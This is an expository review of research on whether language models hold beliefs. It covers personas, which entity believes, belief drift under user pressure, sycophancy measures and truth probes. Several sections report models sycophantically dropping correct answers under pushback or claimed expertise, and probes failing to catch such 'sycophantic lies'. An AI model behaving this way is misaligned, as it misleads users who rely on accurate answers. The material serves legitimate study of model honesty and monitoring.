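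An author has beliefs too, though. A novelist who writes a speech for Aristotle still knows that the Earth orbits the Sun. A model that speaks as Darwin while its probe scores stay low for Darwin's errors looks a little like that novelist. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is any agency behind the Assistant. They consider that the model might play the Assistant for purposes of its own, or that it might work more like an operating system, running the character with no aim beyond accuracy.

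In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the Assistant falls among the characters a model can play. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, averaged the internal activations for each role, and looked for the main dimensions along which the averages differed. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. In every model, the dimension that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like consultant and evaluator, which were close to the default Assistant, to roles like bard and ghost.

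Moving a model along this dimension changes what it says about itself. When Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and a user asked where it came from, it said that Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Models also moved away from the Assistant end without being pushed when conversations were about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, but hardly at all when they were helping with code.

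Personas assigned in a prompt aren't stable either. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models fictional roles, such as the vampire Lestat, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to their default behaviour, especially when users wanted help with ordinary tasks.

### Four candidates for the believer

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask what, if anything, has beliefs when a language model answers. The trained model is the simplest candidate, because the same weights produce every answer. They report three objections from Chalmers. A trained model is an abstract object, like a program, which exists even when nobody is running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas a believer should change when it learns something. And its behaviour varies so much between conversations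 that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. Treating the computer that runs the model as the believer doesn't help, since one computer handles many conversations at once and one conversation can move between computers.

Chalmers prefers to attribute beliefs to an entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar view, on which the believer is a single instance of the model. They argue that more than the transcript carries over from earlier text, because the model stores some of its activations for each token and uses them to compute later ones. In an experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the line towards that word. If the service switches to another model halfway through, the new model has to compute its own activations from the transcript, and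 these may lead to a different ending. Chalmers would say that the same entity continues after the switch, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that a new one begins.

A model's persona can also change during a conversation. Chalmers gets emails from people who say that a conscious being has emerged in their chats, and he calls this being Aura. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, a long conversation about Qwen's inner experience pushed it towards similar behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and edited only the stored activations from the model's own earlier turns, moving them towards the Assistant persona. They asked the model who it was ten times with the edit and ten times without. It always called itself a language model with the edit and a ghost in the machine without it. They call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly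 through these stored activations.

Their third candidate is therefore the persona within an instance, so when Aura replaces the Assistant, one believer replaces another. Each believer then has a more coherent set of beliefs and values. But Aura starts with access to everything the Assistant was thinking, and people don't usually say that a new person appears when someone's character changes. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, kept his memories, and most of us would say he was still Gage.

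The remaining candidate for what holds the beliefs is the persona across instances. If a user loses the account on which Aura appeared and gets the same model to take on the same character in a new chat, it is natural to say that Aura is back. One objection is that the two conversations share no memories, so one user may give Aura good reason to believe that an event happened while another gives it good reason to believe the opposite. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than one person believing different things at different times because of different experiences. Their reply works when the evidence differs, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction when two conversations contain the same evidence and Aura still gives opposite answers.

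Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile that a model tends to settle into and is hard to dislodge from. They count the Assistant, the malicious character behind emergent misalignment and, more tentatively, Aura. They consider Darwin only a role that the Assistant plays, and cite Sturgeon and colleagues' results as evidence that such roles are shallow. On this account, affirming the aether as Darwin and denying it as the Assistant are different kinds of speech act by the same believer, so they don't conflict. However, the line between a role and a persona is hard to draw. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but more thorough training can produce a Voldemort that complies with them.

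Evidence for the two persona views is still thin. Both are stronger if personas are separate regions with gaps between them rather than points on a continuum, and the view that the believer is a persona across instances almost requires such gaps. Beckmann and Butlin do not decide whether the believer is the instance or one of the two kinds of persona. They cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that an internal score for truth can depend on the persona. On the other side, Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests that separate instances share many beliefs. It may be best to choose the believer according to the belief, attributing facts learned in training to something wider than one conversation, and attributing to the instance alone beliefs about what a user has just said.

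### Which answers have to agree

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same model in separate conversations. Each asks the default Assistant whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Each then discusses the model's inner life for hours, until it adopts a persona called Aura, and asks Aura the same question. Neither gives the model any information about the drugs. The table shows which pairs of answers would have to agree for one believer to be consistent.

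| Pair of answers | Trained model | Instance | Persona within an instance | Persona across instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's Assistant, asked twice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's Assistant and Ana's Aura | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ana's Assistant and Ben's Assistant | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ana's Assistant and Ben's Aura | Yes | No | No | No |

If Ana's Assistant says yes and Ben's says no, someone on warfarin has received a wrong answer, whoever holds the beliefs. The two answers are a contradiction if the believer is the trained model or the Assistant persona across conversations, but if each instance is a separate believer, they are a disagreement like one between two pharmacists.

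A tester can collect the data without first deciding who or what the believer is. If the tester samples each row separately and reports four rates of disagreement, readers with different views of the believer can decide which rates to count as inconsistency. The first row also serves as the baseline, because its classification is the same under all four candidates.

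## Answers that change in the course of a conversation

In a long conversation, a model may change its answer because the user has given it a good reason, or only because the user keeps objecting. A change of belief is belief revision if new evidence or argument supports it, and belief drift if not. Both can lead to the same answer, so a tester can't tell them apart just by comparing the model's original and new answers.

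### A test result and a bare challenge

Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 0.30. The user then reports a test result that is four times likelier in people with the disease than in people without it. As in the earlier diabetes example, Bayes' theorem raises 0.30 to about 0.63. In terms of odds, it is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | disease) / P(evidence | no disease).

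The test result raises the odds from 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, to 1.71, which gives a credence of 1.71/2.71, or about 0.63. If the user writes only "Are you sure?", the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.30. A model that moves to 0.63 after the test result has revised its belief, but the same move after the bare challenge is drift.

Even a challenge that gives no reason can be some evidence of an error, if users ask "Are you sure?" more often when the model is wrong. Suppose they are twice as likely to ask it after a wrong answer. A model that was 90 per cent confident should then lower its confidence to about 82 per cent (from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 4.5 to 1) but give the same answer.

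### Before and after debate, persuasion, reading and research

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after four activities, including debate and persuasion. In debates, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind with a set technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. Both used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns.

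In the other two activities, nobody tried to persuade the model. It either read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched political topics on the web, and it answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control.

Each time, the model stated its belief by choosing between two opposing statements. It also chose an action, in some cases by selecting a software tool, and another model judged which position the action implied. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, implies support for veganism. The table gives the percentages of stated beliefs and actions that changed, in that order. The persuasion figures cover only the technique of giving facts.

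| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
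| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

In every model, research changed fewer stated beliefs than reading did, perhaps because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries in context. Debate and persuasion changed many more, but those tests also used different questions. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7 per cent of its stated beliefs and 9.9 per cent of its actions. Unless the judging model's mistakes explain the gap, a tester who asked only for opinions would have missed most of the change.

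These figures count every change, whether or not the argument was good. A good argument about a moral dilemma should sometimes change a model's answer. Geng and colleagues also chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, so the rates may be much lower for questions on which models agree. Claude often refused these requests, and Geng and colleagues think this helped it convince its partner that a request was harmful. Some of the partner's changes may therefore have been corrections.

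In the debates, each model was told to take a side and convince its opponent. If that side differed from the model's original answer, simply continuing to argue for it at the end would count as a change of belief.

The main results also lack a baseline in which the model is asked again after an unrelated conversation. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that a model's answers to a multiple-choice question drift at first even when it only answers the same question repeatedly. A model that chose at random between two answers each time would change about half of them, so chance can't explain GPT-5's 72.7 per cent, but it could account for part of the smaller figures.

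Geng and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to relevant information by removing from the political texts the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. Across three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 per cent of cases when it read the full texts, and in 90 per cent after they removed 200 sentences. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 90 per cent of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so those sentences were enough to produce the effect. A long book can also contain many sentences that support a political outlook without mentioning gun control. The experiment doesn't show whether the changes were revision or drift.

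### When a model should stand its ground

The more confident a model is in an answer, the less readily it should give way. Suppose a user raises an objection that is four times likelier if the model's answer is wrong. A model that was 95 per cent confident should fall to 83 per cent and keep its answer, while one that was 70 per cent confident should fall to 37 per cent and change it. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a test along these lines. A model passes if, on average, it defers to the user no more often when its confidence is high than when it is low, regardless of how often it defers overall.

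Two equal credences can rest on different amounts of evidence, so confidence doesn't settle the matter. If you know nothing about a coin and then see one head in two tosses, or 20 heads in 40, you should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50 per cent. After 12 heads in 16 more tosses, your estimate should rise to 70 per cent if you had first seen two tosses, but only to 57 per cent if you had first seen 40.

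Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to measure how much weight models give to earlier evidence. They gave nine open models either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the totals, then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. An ideal reasoner would give the old evidence the weight of 64 tosses in either form. The models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 tosses as a full record and 9 to 151 as a summary, and a model with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 tosses in both forms. A chatbot that replaces old messages with a summary may therefore give the same answer as before but change it much more or less easily in response to new evidence.

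Some claims have so much evidence behind them that a user's objections should make almost no difference. If a model's credence is 0.999, an objection with a likelihood ratio of four against the claim should lower it only to 0.996. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* pressed models on basic truths in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Most did not keep a stable picture of the world. Some recent models held on to certain key truths better but still gave way under pressure. Size may matter too, since Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that the smallest of six models they tried to persuade, Llama 3.2 3B, was extremely compliant.

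Pressure doesn't change every answer. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed a question with many copies of the same assertion. Some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many repetitions, and some never. They proved, under assumptions that include an unlimited context window, that the model's internal state approaches a limit as the copies accumulate. This is roughly because the model takes weighted averages over the text, and adding identical copies eventually stops changing an average. Whether the answer flips depends on that limit, which varies with the question and the model.

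Independent evidence should accumulate without such a limit. Ten independent witnesses whose reports each have a likelihood ratio of four should multiply the odds by about a million, while one witness repeating the same report ten times should add little after the first. It makes sense for a model to stop responding to repetition, but the model may still have given the first assertion too much weight.

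### Do models update as Bayesians?

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' theorem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that Chen's team compared each model's conclusions about four hypotheses with those that followed from its own probabilities, much as Pal and colleagues did with diabetes.

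The models made nearly Bayesian updates when the evidence was presented in some ways and used a rule of thumb when it was presented in others. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities were poor, so combining them correctly with Bayes' theorem led to poor conclusions. Departing from the theorem is therefore a sign of incoherence, but it doesn't always make the answer worse.

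Reasoning greatly affects how well models update their probabilities. Filbry and colleagues tested models on a guessing game and on identifying invented proteins from experiments. Without written reasoning, all five models soon departed far from Bayes' theorem. With written reasoning, the three models capable of it made almost exact updates in the simple version of the protein task. In a version too hard to solve by formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right probabilities only when it could run code.

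They also found that conversation can make answers more consistent. They asked for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95 per cent with critics, and checked whether the answers could all be right. When each question came in a separate chat, most models broke each consistency rule more than half the time. When the questions came in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in three of 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B in one. In a single chat, the model can adjust each answer to fit the earlier ones.

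Long interactions can have the opposite effect. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates in games became less Bayesian as play went on. *AGM-Bench* found that seven models readily accepted new information but dropped unrelated beliefs and kept using information that had been withdrawn. Models trained to reason revised their beliefs better after one change, but their performance declined faster over a series of changes.

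*Are language models rational?* objects that Bayesian norms of updating don't yet apply to many language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that can't perceive anything. An experimenter can avoid this problem by declaring certain statements to be evidence, but in ordinary conversation the model has to work out which of the user's remarks are evidence.

### Staying, updating and ignoring

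*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test in which a program can calculate the right belief at every turn. In one task, the model is given a list of possible rules, such as "the three numbers add up to more than 10". Each turn then shows whether a particular triple of numbers fits a hidden rule, and the model must list the rules that remain possible. In the other task, the model uses instrument readings to find a fault in a circuit.

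A model can fail in three ways:

- Failed Stay: it changes its list when new evidence is redundant.
- Failed Update: it doesn't reach the right list after a correction to earlier evidence.
- Failed Isolation: it gets the list right from the evidence alone but wrong when the conversation also contains irrelevant pressure.

In the rule-discovery cases, Qwen3.5-9B failed to stay 47 per cent of the time, failed to update 60 per cent of the time, and failed to isolate the evidence 84 per cent of the time. Instructing the model to track the evidence carefully helped little, but training helped more. In a smaller pilot with irrelevant material, three stronger models, including GPT-5.2, had error rates of 20 to 47 per cent.

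The main failure rates are higher than a user would typically experience, because a case counts as failed if any of three attempts fails. If attempts are independent, a rate of 47 per cent corresponds to about 19 per cent per attempt. Random errors can also look like failures of isolation. A model that answers each version correctly 90 per cent of the time, regardless of pressure, would still fail about 25 per cent of cases under this rule.

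Xu and colleagues found that appeals to authority did the most damage of the kinds of pressure they tried. An authority's opinion is irrelevant by definition in BeliefTrack, but outside the test, a doctor's opinion about a diagnosis is evidence. They warn that a model that filters out too much could respond less to legitimate feedback.

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) found a similar tension when models had to track a user's beliefs. Their 2,400 conversation histories, each 10 to 50 sessions long, include some in which evidence changes the user's mind and some in which the model might nudge the user towards a new view. Models that adapted strongly to the user were prone to drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed genuine changes of mind.

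### A changed answer without a changed belief

Older studies found that assistants sometimes abandon correct answers when a user disagrees, and that accuracy can fall when a user merely asks for reassurance. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues that such results don't by themselves show a change of belief, which would be a change in what the model is committed to. The model may instead have worked out the answer again and got a different result, or it may have changed its role in the conversation, for example from advising the user to deferring to them.

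Wu makes the point more precise using a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On this theory, believing a claim means having a credence in it that stays above one half under any supposition one's other beliefs leave open. If a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and its other beliefs leave open that a user might doubt this, its credence should stay above one half when it learns that a user does. Bayesian updating on the doubt then can't lead it to believe the opposite. If it says "Sydney" after the challenge, either its first answer or its new one didn't express such a belief, or the model didn't update as the theory requires, and the experiments don't show which of these happened.

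A model's answers may change during a conversation without the model having changed its mind. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, but their answers implied different targets as the game went on. The models may never have settled on a target.

### Separating revision from drift

A user's opinion can be both evidence and pressure to agree. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking a model for a probability in three versions of a prompt: with no opinion, with a named person's opinion, and with the same opinion as the user's own. If the probability moves further when the opinion is the user's, the extra movement counts as sycophancy, or excessive agreement. On average, this extra movement would take a probability of 50 per cent to about 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5,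 and to about 76 for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. The user's opinion sometimes brought a model closer to the Bayesian answer by accident, because the model had responded too little to the evidence. A tester who checked only the final probability could mistake this for good reasoning.

A tester can also vary the quality of the evidence while holding the pressure fixed. Suppose the chatbot has put the chance of kidney disease at 0.30. In every version the user replies, "I disagree. I think it is kidney disease", with the same tone and number of turns. The user then adds one statement, which is stronger evidence in some versions than in others.

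| What the user adds | Likelihood ratio | Credence should become |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.30 |
| The patient's favourite colour | 1 | 0.30 |
| A symptom twice as likely with the disease | 2 | 0.46 |
| A test result four times as likely with the disease | 4 | 0.63 |
| A test result four times as likely without the disease | 1/4 | 0.10 |

If L is the likelihood ratio, the tester can fit the line

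change in log-odds = a + b · log(L).

Here a measures the effect of the pressure and b the response to evidence. Ideally a is 0 and b is 1, though a slightly positive a is reasonable if users' opinions tend to be right. Suppose the model moves to 0.50 after the objection alone and to 0.80 when the user adds the positive test. The objection has multiplied its odds by 2.3, and the test has multiplied them by a further 4, as it should. The model has shifted under pressure but still responded correctly to the evidence. A model that moves to 0.63 whatever the user adds is responding only to the pressure, so its b is 0.

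In open conversation, the tester often can't say how strong the evidence is. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a test that doesn't require knowing its strength. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change of belief, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. Over many conversations, its high credences therefore shouldn't tend to rise or fall. A tendency to rise further suggests entrenchment, while a tendency to fall back suggests overreaction. Random error in the reported credences also makes high ones tend to fall back, so the tester has to correct for it.

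The tester should include conversations in which the user argues for the opposite conclusion, and others in which the user only repeats the question. After the last answer, the tester can ask the model to set the argument aside and give its own estimate. If the estimate returns to 0.30 when the user has offered no evidence, the model was probably deferring to the user rather than changing its belief.

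## Looking inside the model for a single belief

When a model is asked to set an argument aside and give its own estimate, that estimate may be as much a performance as its other answers. Some researchers therefore search the model's activations for the kind of internal state that representationalists count as a belief.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe turns the activations a model computes for a statement into a score between 0 and 1. To train one, researchers run statements known to be true or false through the model and record its activations at one layer and one token. They usually choose the last token, because information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann explain in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that in "The earth is round", the activations at "The" can't reflect the rest of the sentence, but those at "round" can.

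The activations form a list of numbers, x, often thousands of entries long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A simple way to choose the weights, described in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (2.5, 1.5) for the true statements and (0.5, 1.5) for the false ones. Then w is (2, 0), and setting b to −3 gives a score of 0.5 to a point halfway between the averages.

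| Statement | Activations | w · x + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Penguins are birds | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Paris is in Germany | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Penguins are fish | (0, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |

If "Ottawa is in Canada" produces the activations (2.5, 0), the total is 2 and the score is 0.88. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the score. Many find w and b with logistic regression instead, which adjusts them until the scores fit the labels as well as possible.

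Such probes can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that used layer 12 of Llama 3 8B to classify 94 per cent of a set of clear-cut statements correctly. But training penalises the probe for bad scores, not the model, so a score of 0.73 is the probe's estimate of the label rather than the model's credence, and the two may differ.

### What a probe may detect instead

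A probe trained to detect truth can rely on anything that correlates with truth in its training statements. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also much more likely to occur in text than "Paris is in Germany", so a probe could tell the two apart by likelihood alone. The probe in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* may have this weakness. Training on common misconceptions, which are false but often stated, would help separate likelihood from truth. But researchers can train only on statements whose truth is settled, and most settled truths are also widely believed.

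Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B using simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes generally did well on subjects left out of the training, but five out of six did worse than chance on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored negation would make the same mistakes. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data did little to improve results on negated scientific facts. Later work cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes truth with a feature that depends on negation, and that training on both kinds of statement separates them.

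A probe trained on ordinary conversation may have learned to recognise the answer the model is supposed to give rather than the correct one, and this is harder to rule out because the two are the same there. If someone tells the model to lie, such a probe will rank false answers above true ones. Random scores would rank about half the pairs correctly, so a probe that gets nearly all of them wrong must still be using information related to the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* concludes that a score below chance doesn't by itself show that the model has lost track of the truth. It recommends comparing one fixed probe's results across contexts and reporting them beside those of probes retrained in each context.

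### Four standards for an internal belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging how closely an internal state resembles a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means the scores are mostly right on subjects the model should know about. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because a probe for "true and easy to verify online" would pass the same tests.

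For scores to be coherent, those of a claim and its negation should add up to about 1, rewording should make little difference, and the method should also work on compound sentences. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without labels. But coherence isn't enough to pick out truth, because the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on LLaMA 30B, the scores were coherent but only 50 to 57 per cent accurate, where 50 is the minimum.

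Use means that the state affects what the model does in the way a belief should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" scores as false, the model should recommend something else. Use of a belief is harder to test than use of grammatical information, because an honest model and a deceptive one could have the same belief and act on it in opposite ways.

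Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects, so a probe trained on cities also works on plants or job applicants. Without uniformity, we can learn little from a probe about questions whose answers we don't already know, which are the questions we most need it for.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree. A completely uniform model would have a single direction at one layer that marks truth for every sentence, while a model with no uniformity would lack such a direction even within a narrow subject. They expect real models to fall in between. A model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal state would represent them.

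They also call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since its purpose is to make the state readable to us, and what counts as readable depends on our methods. For example, probes work better at later layers on logically more complex sentences. This looks like a lack of uniformity to someone who always reads the same layer, but the same model could count as highly uniform if we had a theory that predicted the right layer for each sentence. But if truth pointed one way along a direction for some subjects and the opposite way for others, reading both would count as using two methods.

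These standards concern a model's beliefs at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what should stay the same during a conversation, partly because philosophers disagree about such requirements even for people. A model could therefore meet all four standards in two conversations even if its beliefs in one contradict its beliefs in the other.

### Applying the standards

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards to the combined activations at a layer and to single attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Coherence was only moderate. Directions were consistent across subjects when the probes had been trained on diverse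 data. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, so a belief-like state may be located in a specific part of the network. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts.

Their result on uniformity depends on diverse training data, and Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show why that matters in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but none did much better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer for one preferred by a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data at once did well on everything. So a general truth direction exists, but training on one subject may not find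 it. Some of the sycophantic answers may also have been sincere changes of mind, which a good truth probe shouldn't flag as lies.

Ying and colleagues also found directions that each worked for only one subject, and compared their effects with those of a general direction on 1,024 factual questions. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B along a subject-specific direction raised the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average. Pushing it along the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones that is useful for monitoring the model but that the model itself doesn't rely on. If so, the general direction best meets the standard of uniformity but does badly on the standard of use. The effects are small, however, and the test covered only factual questions, although the general direction also reflected sycophancy.

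### Premises, fiction and invented words

A belief should respond to relevant context, and Schouten and colleagues tested whether probe scores do. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest day, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there. These premises should raise the score for "December" and lower the score for "June". For Llama 2 7B, a probe trained without premises gave answers an average score of 0.50 with no premises, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones.

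Premises made of random characters moved the scores by about as much as the real ones, so what looks like sensible updating may be partly error. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved this error. The probe's direction seemed to play some part in the model's reasoning. When Schouten and colleagues pushed the premises towards "false" in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the scores for conclusions that followed from them fell by up to about ten percentage points.

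*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called P-StaT, which uses statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others use invented words that should not appear in any model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Dies and colleagues ran the test on sixteen open models in two ways.

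In the first experiment, they trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true and retrained it. They counted how many actual truths the probe accepted at first but rejected after retraining. As a control, they did the same with random numbers in place of activations. In the second experiment, they asked the model whether a true statement was correct, with and without 100 fictional or invented statements before the question. The table gives the percentage of initially accepted truths that were later rejected, calculated from their counts.

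| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Probe, random | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 59 | 43 |
| Medicines | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 66 | 60 |
| Word meanings | 47 | 6 | 4 | 53 | 45 |

Invented statements caused more disruption than fictional ones in every comparison. Dies and colleagues conclude that a model's judgements of truth are less stable when the new material is unfamiliar. But the two halves of the table measure different things. The probe test changed only the labels, not the model's activations. The 47 per cent is therefore evidence that statements about invented and real words are hard to separate in the activations, not that the model stopped believing any definitions. For cities, relabelling the invented statements caused hardly more disruption than relabelling random numbers.

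In the prompt test, the models did change their answers, but the test had no control with 100 ordinary true statements. Much of the loss may come from putting any long list before the question. The gap between invented and fictional statements, 6 to 17 percentage points, is better evidence that unfamiliarity has an effect.

### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth direction over the course of a conversation. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half with "yes" as the right answer, and gave each one to the model, usually Gemma 3 27B, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They read the activations at the answer word and trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, using general questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

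They summarised the results in a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's total for answer a to question q, before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

summed over the questions. If "No" gets 3 and "Yes" gets −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5. If a conversation changes these to −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative margin means that, overall, the wrong answers look more factual to the probe than the right ones.

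In the first test, a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, and in one the model said that the Earth was larger than the Sun. The announcement greatly weakened the separation between right and wrong answers to other questions, and the examples reversed it. A similar probe for ethics also reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model should give, so they trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day. This meant it had to rely on something that stayed the same in both. They used this probe in the rest of the study.

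They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had produced them, though it had not. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed about the same in both conversations, but it became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (roughly, conscious experiences). The percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly changed in a similar way.

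| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99 | 12 | 95 | 95 |
| The model's identity | 90 | 27 | 87 | 63 |
| Consciousness | 86 | 46 | 36 | not tested |
| Chakras | 78 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The correct answers to some of the questions about consciousness are debatable, which is partly why Lampinen and colleagues added chakras as a topic. The effect was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation, so the result didn't depend on using someone else's words. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The reversal appeared at about the layer where the probe first became reliable and lasted through the later layers.

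Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. It barely moved after Gemma's side of the conversation included a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and moved more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma.

In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows or believes. That seems right, since someone persuaded by an argument wouldn't change sides with every message. In the chakra conversation, they added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies, and the margin recovered only partly.

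### Why the two studies differ

Sturgeon and colleagues found that telling a model to be Darwin did little to make a probe classify Darwin's errors as true, while Lampinen and colleagues found a complete reversal. Both studies concern role-play, but they differ in several ways.

| | Prompted personas | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B | Mainly Gemma 3 27B |
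| Claims | What people of the persona's era believed | What the conversation was about |
| Where the probe was read | End of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
| How the role was marked | Named openly in the system prompt | Built up through the model's replies |
| Result | A small, selective shift | A reversal on the topic |

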